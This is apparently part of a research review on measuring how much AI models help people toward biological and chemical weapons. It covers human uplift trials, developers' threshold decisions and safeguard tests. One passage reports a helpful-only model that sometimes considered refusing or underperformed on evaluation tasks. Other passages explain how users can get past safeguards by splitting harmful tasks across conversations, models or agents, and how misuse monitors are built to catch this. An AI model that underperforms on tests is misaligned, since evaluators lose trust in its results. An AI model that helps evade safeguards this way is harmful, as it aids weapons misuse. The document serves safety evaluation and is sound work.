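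A similar gap between models and their users appears on harmless exam questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 general-knowledge and reasoning questions with help from one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. A developer therefore can't infer uplift from a benchmark score alone, whether the score is high or low. On multiple-choice questions, though, the score does indicate how well a person could do by always accepting the model's answer, which takes no skill.

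The non-scientists' part of Zhang and colleagues' study took two months, and a new model came out partway through. All the models the study tested are now well behind the best available, so the same novices would probably score higher today. Chang and colleagues trained a model to imitate users, which improved its predictions of how accurate people would be with a model's help. Developers could perhaps use such simulated users between human trials, but only if researchers keep checking them against real people.

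### Choosing, judging and combining

Someone whose bread keeps coming out flat can ask a chatbot for help, but they have to choose what to ask about, such as the yeast or the oven. They also have to judge whether each answer is right and combine the answers into a better recipe. The study partly answers whether a person needs to know a subject already to do this, because it observed some of these skills much better than others.

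The study hardly tested whether novices could choose the right question. The team gave participants a written problem, so they had to decide how to approach it but not which problem needed solving. One participant broke a World Class Biology problem into smaller pieces, asked a model about them, and added questions about unfamiliar terms. Safety researchers worry about this same kind of splitting, though here the participant did it for convenience. The results show that someone who doesn't know the field can get a much better answer when given a precise question, but not that they could have come up with the question themselves.

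A novice could ask a model what to ask, but in a dangerous task that tends to reveal the purpose. Someone with partial knowledge can supply their own questions, as the team did for the study's participants, and should also be better at spotting a wrong answer. The study did not test such people, who might gain more from a model than its novices did, or might gain less because they would also do better without one.

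The evidence on judging answers is much better. Participants with models were overconfident, though less so than the control group. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls. Having several models sometimes helped. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether a step would work, and looked it up elsewhere. For most of the dangerous tasks that worry biologists, a person who is wrong more than half the time when certain would waste a lot of effort.

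Combining answers mattered mainly in the programming and design tasks. Models raised the average score on one programming task from 16.7% to 77.8%, but nobody scored above zero on another, with or without them. Even in Long-Form Virology, participants did not have to plan the whole task, because its designers had already divided it into six ordered parts.

Researchers could measure these skills separately. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did this with a harmless school science task. It gave students ready-made prompts, some clear and some vague, and recorded which ones they accepted, whether they judged the AI's answers correctly, and whether they asked follow-up questions. Students who had attended a short workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. The workshop students also asked more follow-up questions after accepting a vague prompt.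 Both groups judged answers more accurately after a clear prompt than after a vague one. A person who writes vague prompts may therefore get less useful answers and have more trouble telling whether they are right. However, the students only chose among prompts and did not write their own.

### What participants wrote about refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Scale AI's summary rephrases this as participants "indicating no meaningful barriers", but the evidence is weaker than either wording suggests.

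The 89.6% figure comes from the same labelling of written notes. It is the share of cases left after the labelling model found complaints about safety filters or refusals in 10.4%. The form asked participants when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but it did not ask specifically about refusals. Someone who got a refusal, switched to another model and forgot about it would therefore count as having had no difficulty.

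The percentages also can't be shares of 57 people. Together they fit a total of 77, with 89.6% being 69 out of 77. Perhaps the team counted each person once for every task set they worked on, in which case the ten non-scientists are weighted most heavily.

A separate label, for refusals by a model, raises more doubt about the method. It appears in 24.7% of cases with models and 22.1% of cases without them. A model couldn't have refused people who worked without one, so the label must often have marked something else. Counting refusals directly in the query logs would give a far better measure.

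Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The study did not compare the two approaches. Participants often checked answers or compared models, which would expose some false answers, and a false answer would also mislead an honest researcher who asked the same question.

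### Whether the tasks were too benign

The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with help from a chatbot, argues that the study reveals little about weapons. The author considers Long-Form Virology the only task set with real dual-use potential. The post argues that the other questions were too benign for safeguards to block, so the lack of complaints about refusals is unsurprising.

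The objection is partly right. Two of the four models the team tested alone on Long-Form Virology refused most or all of it, so that set clearly touched on something sensitive. But the paper notes that models also refused tasks in other sets. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the Virology Capabilities Test, calls expert-level troubleshooting "inherently dual-use", so "benign" is too strong a word for that test, even if most people asking such questions are honest researchers.

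Benign questions are also the ones that matter for decomposition. The study gives good evidence that people can get a lot of help with questions that models are willing to answer. It gives no evidence on whether those answers would add up to a dangerous capability, because the tasks were independent and the team scored each one separately.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge mostly methodological limitations. The available models changed during the study, participants knew whether they had models, some questions were online, and the team can't rule out that controls secretly used a chatbot. They also say their results cover only digital work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) makes the same point, contrasting their test of knowledge and reasoning with a trial of physical laboratory work. These warnings are fair, but they don't address whether the questions were dangerous enough to support Zhang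 and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" novices.

*Novice Uplift?* makes a better-supported point about requests split across models. The paper cites Jones and colleagues' work on combining safe models as a reason to offer participants several, but it doesn't report whether anyone divided a sensitive request among them or changed models after a refusal. The logs might show some switching, but they couldn't show how well a person with something to hide would do, because the participants were paid by the hour to answer test questions and had no reason to disguise them. The blog post suggests studying this first in a field such as computer security, where researchers can contain the results. Researchers could also use a harmless secret. They could tell two chatbots to protect Ana's salary, give participants access to both, and count how many work it out by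 getting one average from each chatbot.

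## A randomised trial in a working laboratory

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were several times as accurate with chatbots as without them, but they only answered questions and wrote code on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work by hand for eight weeks. About as many people completed the main sequence of tasks without models as with them. But so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

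### Earlier studies with people

Two studies from January 2024 tested only written work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a helpful-only model and the students used the ordinary one, so it isn't clear whether the experts gained more because of their knowledge or because their model never refused.

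In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for biological attacks over seven weeks. Eight teams had the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023, and four had only the internet. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale, and those made with chatbots averaged 0.22 points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a much stronger conclusion from RAND's publication of the study, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, but a comparison of eight teams with four is too small to establish this.

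*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, measured uplift in hands-on laboratory work rather than on paper. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless procedure that takes three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three with only the internet. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

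### Eight weeks with little guidance

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the team randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI during the study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

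Participants with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. These ran without the developers' safety filters. Hong and colleagues don't describe the systems as helpful-only, so the models may still have refused some requests.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, cloning and virus production formed the core series, which models how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate so that participants would not learn to make anything dangerous.

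Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested their ability to work out what to ask, which Zhang and colleagues could hardly test.

### The primary outcome

A trial with five tasks produces many possible comparisons, and a team that chose among them afterwards could probably find one that favoured its views. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers publicly record their plan before the trial starts, including the primary outcome, which is the main measure they will use to judge the result. Hong and colleagues chose the share of participants who completed all three core tasks as their primary outcome.

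The team changed some details later. After the trial had ended, for example, they lowered the success criterion for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. This late change is less worrying because the people who assessed the samples and planned the analysis did not yet know who had used models.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

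The table gives the results for each task. (Some of the percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.)

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
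| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059). That figure comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would roughly double it.

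Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other, which could bias this comparison despite the random assignment. The team also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Models probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence is not strong.

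### Statistical power

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. All four of these completion rates were far too high, mostly because the later tasks were harder than expected. For example, Hong and colleagues had expected 58.5% of the control group to succeed at cloning, but only 18.4% did.

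With so few successes, even a large effect would have been hard to detect. If ten people had completed the core sequence with models and five without, a doubling of the success rate, the trial's own test would have given a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant. Significance would have required 13 successes with models against five without. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

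A trial with 90% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 350 people in each group. The actual trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, so making it four or five times larger would be very expensive.

Choosing better tasks could help more. The Los Alamos team recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a high success rate without the model leaves little room for improvement. Hong and colleagues' core sequence met this condition, but it was also too hard for nearly everyone with a model. Ideally, few people could complete the task without a model but many could with one, and such tasks are hard to find without a large pilot study.

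The Los Alamos team goes further and argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all. It prefers detailed records of where people get stuck and how they use the model. Such records are valuable for understanding why a model helps, but they can't show whether three successes out of five with the model, against one out of five without it, was luck. If the model had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time.

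OpenAI makes a better criticism, that significance tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms. In safety work, missing a real danger may be much worse. For catching such dangers, the upper end of a confidence interval is more informative than whether a result is significant.

### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which updates prior assumptions with the data to work out how probable each possible effect is. They used weak prior assumptions and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, models multiply a novice's chance of success by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

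If 20% of novices can complete a task without a model, a ratio of 1.42 means that about 28% can complete it with one. At the lower end of the interval, the model would reduce the share from 20% to 15%, and at the upper end it would raise it to 52%. Both a ratio of 1, which means no effect, and a doubling are well inside the interval. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little. This is a decent reason to expect some benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

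Hong and colleagues emphasise the upper end, which they say probably rules out effects larger than 2.62 times. This seems reasonable for the average novice using models from mid-2025, as long as the statistical assumptions hold. But the team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and a limit on the average effect doesn't limit how much the most capable user could gain.

The same analysis, which allows for differences in skill, puts the ratio for the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task estimate across the three core tasks would give about 2.9, but that assumes the tasks are independent. Models may not have helped with cloning at all.

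### Progress within tasks

Someone who nearly finishes a task and someone who never starts it both count as failures. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with models had a larger share of people reach each step, except the last step of cloning. The probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

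The count of 21 out of 22 steps makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a lead at the start tends to carry through to later ones. Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that work had started or requesting any materials.

Speed is perhaps more relevant to safety. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues suggest that those who got further might eventually have finished, and a person working outside a study has no eight-week deadline. The trial can't confirm that they would have finished, because some may have stopped at a step they would never have managed.

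### How participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but cloning went badly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. They made their first request for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

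Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The control group's belief may reflect the models' reputation more than their usefulness, since its members could not test it.

Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and suggest that getting good help may take more skill at prompting. But the trial was too small to show whether heavier use helped. Heavier use went with somewhat higher odds of success, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

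### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A bread recipe can tell a beginner to knead the dough until it is elastic, but the beginner still has to learn what elastic dough feels like. Laboratory workers usually learn such skills from a mentor. Many researchers therefore expect the need for tacit knowledge to protect against misuse, even if a model can supply every written fact. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, calls limited tacit knowledge and experimental skills a significant remaining barrier for non-experts.

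The Los Alamos pilot gives an example of general advice that didn't fit a particular laboratory. An early version of the study used a model that could see and speak, and its instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to ChatGPT o1.

Hong and colleagues' results only partly fit the usual account of tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this was much better than anticipated, although their own planning figure was 53%. Cloning had a far lower success rate, at least partly because of wrong information rather than poor technique.

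The trial shows that some novices can learn hands-on skills from videos, written sources and repeated attempts. It can't show how many of the failures were due to missing tacit knowledge, because a person who failed might have lacked a fact, believed a wrong answer, handled the materials badly or run out of time. A future trial could separate these causes by giving one group correct written instructions, so that anyone in that group who still failed would have lacked skill or time rather than information.

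### From written answers to laboratory work

A model can greatly improve someone's written answers without improving their laboratory work as much. On a written test, people are given the question, but at the bench they first have to notice that something has gone wrong. A wrong choice of materials can waste days and block every later step, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark. Better answers also don't help someone whose remaining obstacle is a manual skill.

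The two kinds of study also differ in what the control group can find. Someone with only the internet may struggle to answer an obscure written question but can easily watch a video of a common technique, so a model has less to add in a laboratory study.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, because a model may guide a determined person well even if the average paid volunteer gains little from it. But examples of good guidance don't show that the user could carry it out or couldn't have found it elsewhere.

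Hong and colleagues' trial is also an imperfect guide to what someone could do outside it. It left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make success less likely. On the other hand, participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

The trial gives the least evidence about people who already know part of the task. A trained scientist from a neighbouring field may have the manual skills and lack only a few facts, which is nearly the reverse of a novice's position. Written answers could help such a person much more, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between fields. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but they had excluded anyone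 with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Even GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their cloning result may be the first to go out of date, because newer biology tools make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back.

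## How developers decide whether a capability threshold is crossed

Even Hong and colleagues' trial, with 153 participants, left the effect of models on laboratory work very uncertain. Developers often have only much smaller studies to use when deciding whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, the level at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on who the testers were, what they compared the model with and which version of it they used.

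### What the model could do and what people can get from it

A developer needs to test both a helpful-only model, to estimate how much help a model could give, and the safeguarded model, to estimate how much help people can still get.

Suppose 10% of people can finish a task with the internet, 60% can with the helpful-only model, and 12% can by asking the safeguarded model for the whole thing in one request. The model could add 50 percentage points, and the safeguards seem to remove 48 of them. But if 45% succeed by splitting the task into ordinary questions for the safeguarded model, the safeguards remove only 15 points for people who work that way. The helpful-only result is 60% in both cases, so it doesn't measure this difference.

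Helpful-only testing avoids part of the decomposition problem. A payroll system without its disclosure rule would print Ana's salary, so a tester would have no reason to ask for two averages. Similarly, if skilled testers get little help from a model that answers everything, people who send split requests to the safeguarded version should get little too, because both versions have much the same knowledge. The developer then doesn't need very good safeguards.

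This reasoning is limited because the testers may not think of the question that someone with partial knowledge would ask. They also usually test one model at a time, although Jones and colleagues showed that two models can do more together than either can alone. A helpful-only model may also perform below its ability. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but concluded that this made no significant difference.

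### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, describes these tests in unusual detail. Both releases are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

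Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons with the same potential. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

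Four exercises with people informed the decision on Mythos 5.

| Exercise | Model version | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot | Internal and external specialists | Their own judgement, and earlier models |
| Biological scenario trial | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot | Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist | No control group described |
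| Chemical trial | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot | Seven PhD chemists | Three people with only the internet |
| Crop-protection exercise | Final Mythos 5 | Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model |

The participants could hold long conversations. The crop-protection exercise lasted 16 hours, and red teamers complained that the model lost track of constraints over long sessions. Anthropic says it chose to study long tasks with many steps rather than single exchanges. In that respect, the exercises are much closer than a refusal benchmark to the way a person gradually collects answers.

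CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but none of the four exercises tested such people working alone. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so as a precaution it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence against doing so. This default makes sense when the evidence is so limited. But the classification doesn't measure how much an undergraduate would gain, so it doesn't conflict with the small effects in Hong and colleagues' trial.

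The chemical trial was the only one of the four with an internet-only control group. Anthropic reports significant uplift over that group but gives no scores, and three people are too few to show how large the uplift was. Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to users with more expertise, which fits the concern about people with partial knowledge.

The model also gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantities in separate sessions, which should make decomposition harder. Someone who collects answers from many conversations may end up with pieces that don't fit together and may not know which to trust.

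The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from the crop-protection exercise, in which teams designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

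Generalists taking the top two places is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, this would have happened by luck one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise also can't show that the specialists would otherwise have won. Nor can it confirm the graders' estimate that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools.

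Anthropic argues that the model doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. In the biological trial, every team's plan still had critical gaps when examined closely. Anthropic couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work, which is the most important fact for deciding either way. It says the decision was much less clear than for earlier models and thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

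Some releases get less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, relies on the finding that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison saves effort and is reasonable for judging capability, but any gap in the stronger model's tests also affects the assessment of the weaker one. The comparison doesn't show how well the safeguards work, because a less capable model may have weaker filters.

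### From Mythos 5 to the version the public uses

None of the four exercises used Fable 5. Once Anthropic decided to treat the model as CB-1, public safety depended mainly on Fable 5's filters and on keeping the model from being stolen. In the card's chapter on chemical and biological risk, Anthropic describes no test in which people split a task across conversations or accounts. Elsewhere in the card it reports tests of harmful requests over several turns, but tests within a single conversation don't measure what someone could assemble from several conversations.

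Fable 5's new filters make decomposition harder in one way, because they react to a wide range of biology, which the blogger thezvi calls "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A person who breaks a biology project into innocent-looking parts still has to ask about biology, so a filter that reacts to the subject can catch parts that a filter for harmful intent would miss. The filters also wrongly block biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and that it will make the filters more precise. If it does so by letting more ordinary questions through, people who split up a dangerous task will also be able to get answers to some of those questions.

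When a question triggers Fable 5's filters in Anthropic's own apps, it goes to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user is told about the switch. In other companies' software, the question is blocked by default. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for human experts. Opus 4.8 has its own filters, which these scores don't reflect, but it would still be a knowledgeable source on any question they allow. To measure how much help a patient user of Fable 5 could still get, a tester would have to count the answers from both models.

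Safeguards on the public version don't constrain anyone who steals the model, so the results without safeguards are the relevant ones for that threat. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities. It doesn't believe states are currently prioritising this, and it rates the overall catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

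Draft guidance on misuse risk from NIST, the US standards institute, is relevant to the missing safeguard test. According to Gupta and colleagues, it recommends evaluations that mimic the contexts in which people are expected to use a model, and it refers to the whole "chain of tasks to realize harm". A person with partial knowledge would probably work over several days and might open a second account, so a safeguard test that followed this advice would have to allow both.

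### A decision rule written in advance

Anthropic weighed its evidence by judgement, while Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, wrote a rule and applied it to an unreleased model. Their Threshold Exceedance Framework first specifies who may take part and which threats to consider, then sets criteria for deciding whether the model helps too much.

The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, then came back for four more hours to revise their plans with the model. A second group planned once with only the internet, and a third planned once with the model. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether the model had been used, and another expert joined them if they disagreed strongly.

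The study shows how people divide up a task without being told to. Participants produced 353 plans with the model's help, using 6,829 conversations that contained 27,766 prompts and responses, or about 19 conversations per plan with about four messages each. Experts scored the finished plans, so the scores reflect the combined effect of these conversations. But the paper doesn't report how often the model refused or whether it had refusal training, so the results don't separate the model's capability from the effect of any safeguards it had.

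The main criterion is material uplift, meaning a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Other criteria apply only to plans made with the model. At least 10% of the sampled output must match expert instruction, and the experts' average estimates of success must exceed thresholds based on past attacks. The table gives those thresholds in brackets.

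| Field | Material uplift | Expert-level output | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological results met every criterion. The share of expert-level output was just as high for the chemical results, so looking at that measure alone would have been misleading. A model can give expert-quality explanations without improving a plan beyond what people could do with a search engine.

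Another criterion checks whether the model gave scientific instructions by searching for a technical word, such as "gram", and an instructional word, such as "steps". A bread recipe could meet this criterion, and more than 95% of the plans in every field did, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

The thresholds for success are a bigger problem. Of 387 known chemical plots, 214 led to the use of an agent, which gives the threshold of 55%. Only three of 42 radiological plots did, which gives 7%. A field in which past attackers usually failed therefore gets a threshold that is easier to exceed. If the two fields had swapped thresholds, the chemical plans would have passed on delivery and the radiological ones would have failed. One more successful radiological plot would have raised the radiological threshold from about 7% to nearly 10%.

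It is reasonable to compare experts' estimates with history, because an estimate of 11% means little on its own. But experts' percentages may not correspond to historical frequencies. Only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. The study gives the same 11% for both delivery and mass casualties, as if nearly every delivered attack would cause that many. The scenarios did aim for mass casualties, which may explain part of the difference.

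The framework is weakest for people with partial knowledge. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more than a limited education in the subject, arguing that experts could already plan an attack without a model. This treats ability as all or nothing, but someone may know eight steps out of ten and be stuck on the other two. Requiring both kinds of improvement causes a similar problem. In chemistry, people revising a plan made operational gains close to the threshold, but even a much larger gain would not have counted unless people starting from scratch had also improved.

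Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on adversarial examples and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues say the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again with the same framework. Repeating a human study with safeguards on is probably the best way to measure what help remains, because participants can ask anything they like in any number of conversations. But Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the second test and don't say whether participants tried to work around refusals.

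### Finding out which safeguard did the work

Amazon changed the model's training and its filter before testing again, so an outsider can't tell which change removed the uplift. Mahato's framework deals with a similar uncertainty, about whether the developer's own blocks or a safeguard added by another organisation did the work. A request blocked by the developer never reaches the added safeguard, which gives a simple sum:

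final selectivity = selectivity of the developer's blocks + change due to the added safeguard

Selectivity here is Youden's J, the share of risky requests blocked minus the share of benign requests blocked. The added safeguard can allow an answer, attach a warning, remove part of the answer or refuse, and every action except allowing counts as an intervention. The procedure then looks for the strictest setting at which the upper confidence limit for the intervention rate on legitimate questions is at most 20%. If no setting qualifies, it reports that none is feasible.

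Mahato tested three added safeguards on each of two models. Two of the six combinations passed, both on Claude Opus 4.5, even though neither added safeguard improved selectivity. Opus had already refused all 47 dual-use requests, leaving none for the added safeguards to catch, so the test doesn't show whether those safeguards are useful.

A later test used 104 new pairs of risky and benign requests. Opus alone blocked 92 of the risky requests and 31 of the benign ones. One added safeguard, based on the wording of the answer, caught three of the remaining 12 risky requests without blocking any more benign ones. The other caught none and blocked 11 more benign requests. Neither combination could meet the 20% limit, because Opus alone already blocked 30% of the benign requests.

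Mahato also tested whether AI judges could measure what remained in an answer after a safeguard had edited it. The judges had to recognise in which direction a deliberate edit had changed an answer, and they did so 36 to 59% of the time, far below the required 90%. Asking about one criterion at a time and using a few ordered categories improved their accuracy, but Mahato still treated the original test as failed.

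This failure matters for measuring what help remains after safeguards. A developer can count refusals automatically, but an edited or partial answer may still contain the missing fact. Every test item was also a single request, so the results can't show what several permitted answers reveal together. The framework could cover this if testers scored sets of answers, but they would need much better judges than the ones Mahato tried.

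### When an agent carries out the steps

Most of these tests assume that a person chooses the questions and combines the answers. An agent can do much of that work itself, using software tools and revising its output several times. This could make a model more useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask next. A test of single answers may therefore miss much of what the model can do.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on hazardous biological design tasks. The models' pooled risk score rose from 0.359 with a single attempt to 0.475 with repeated tool use. The comparison without tools was too noisy to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of more attempts. The score measures the models' designs on a benchmark, so it doesn't establish how much a person would gain from using the models.

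Retrying failed steps can greatly raise an agent's success rate on a long task. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish correctly about 36% of the time. If it notices every mistake and gets one independent second try at each step, the figure rises to about 95%. Mythos 5 seems to recover less well than this, since Anthropic's reviewers found that it responded poorly when they pointed out its errors. A modest improvement in checking its own work could therefore raise its success on long tasks much more than its score on single questions.

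Agents also change what safeguards have to detect. A user who gives an agent a whole dangerous project has to reveal the aim, which makes the request easier to refuse. If the user splits the project up instead, each request can cover several steps, so it takes fewer requests than asking about one step at a time. For example, a 40-step task takes four requests if the agent can handle ten steps at a time. Each request reveals more than a single question would, but a monitor has fewer of them to connect.

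The agent may also split a task itself and send parts of it to other models. A safeguard on any one of those models applies only to the part that model receives. If the software that controls the agent runs on the user's computer, even the developer of the main model may see only a series of separate calls. A test of the safeguards would then have to cover every request the agent sends, including those no person wrote.

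## Monitors that judge many requests together

A model may treat the pieces of a task differently depending on how many it sees at once. *Magnet* (2026) compares three ways of giving AI agents the same harmful tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was split across a series of messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when each message in the series went to a new agent. Using separate agents instead of one conversation therefore raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, although this may not happen with every model.

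A stateful monitor is meant to close this gap, and it can span one conversation, one account or many accounts. A wider span covers more of the ways someone might divide a task, but it also includes more requests from people who have nothing to do with that task.

### One conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the most recent comparison of monitors, covers single conversations. It includes about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In 582 of them, an agent completes a harmful task that the user had split into three to thirteen requests, and another 583 show similar but harmless work.

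The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a monitor that always ranks the harmful case higher gets 1. (The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, as the threshold for raising a flag changes.)

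The table gives results on the split tasks for four of the 17 monitor designs, all using the same small model, Gemma 4 26B. In the last two columns, each monitor can flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

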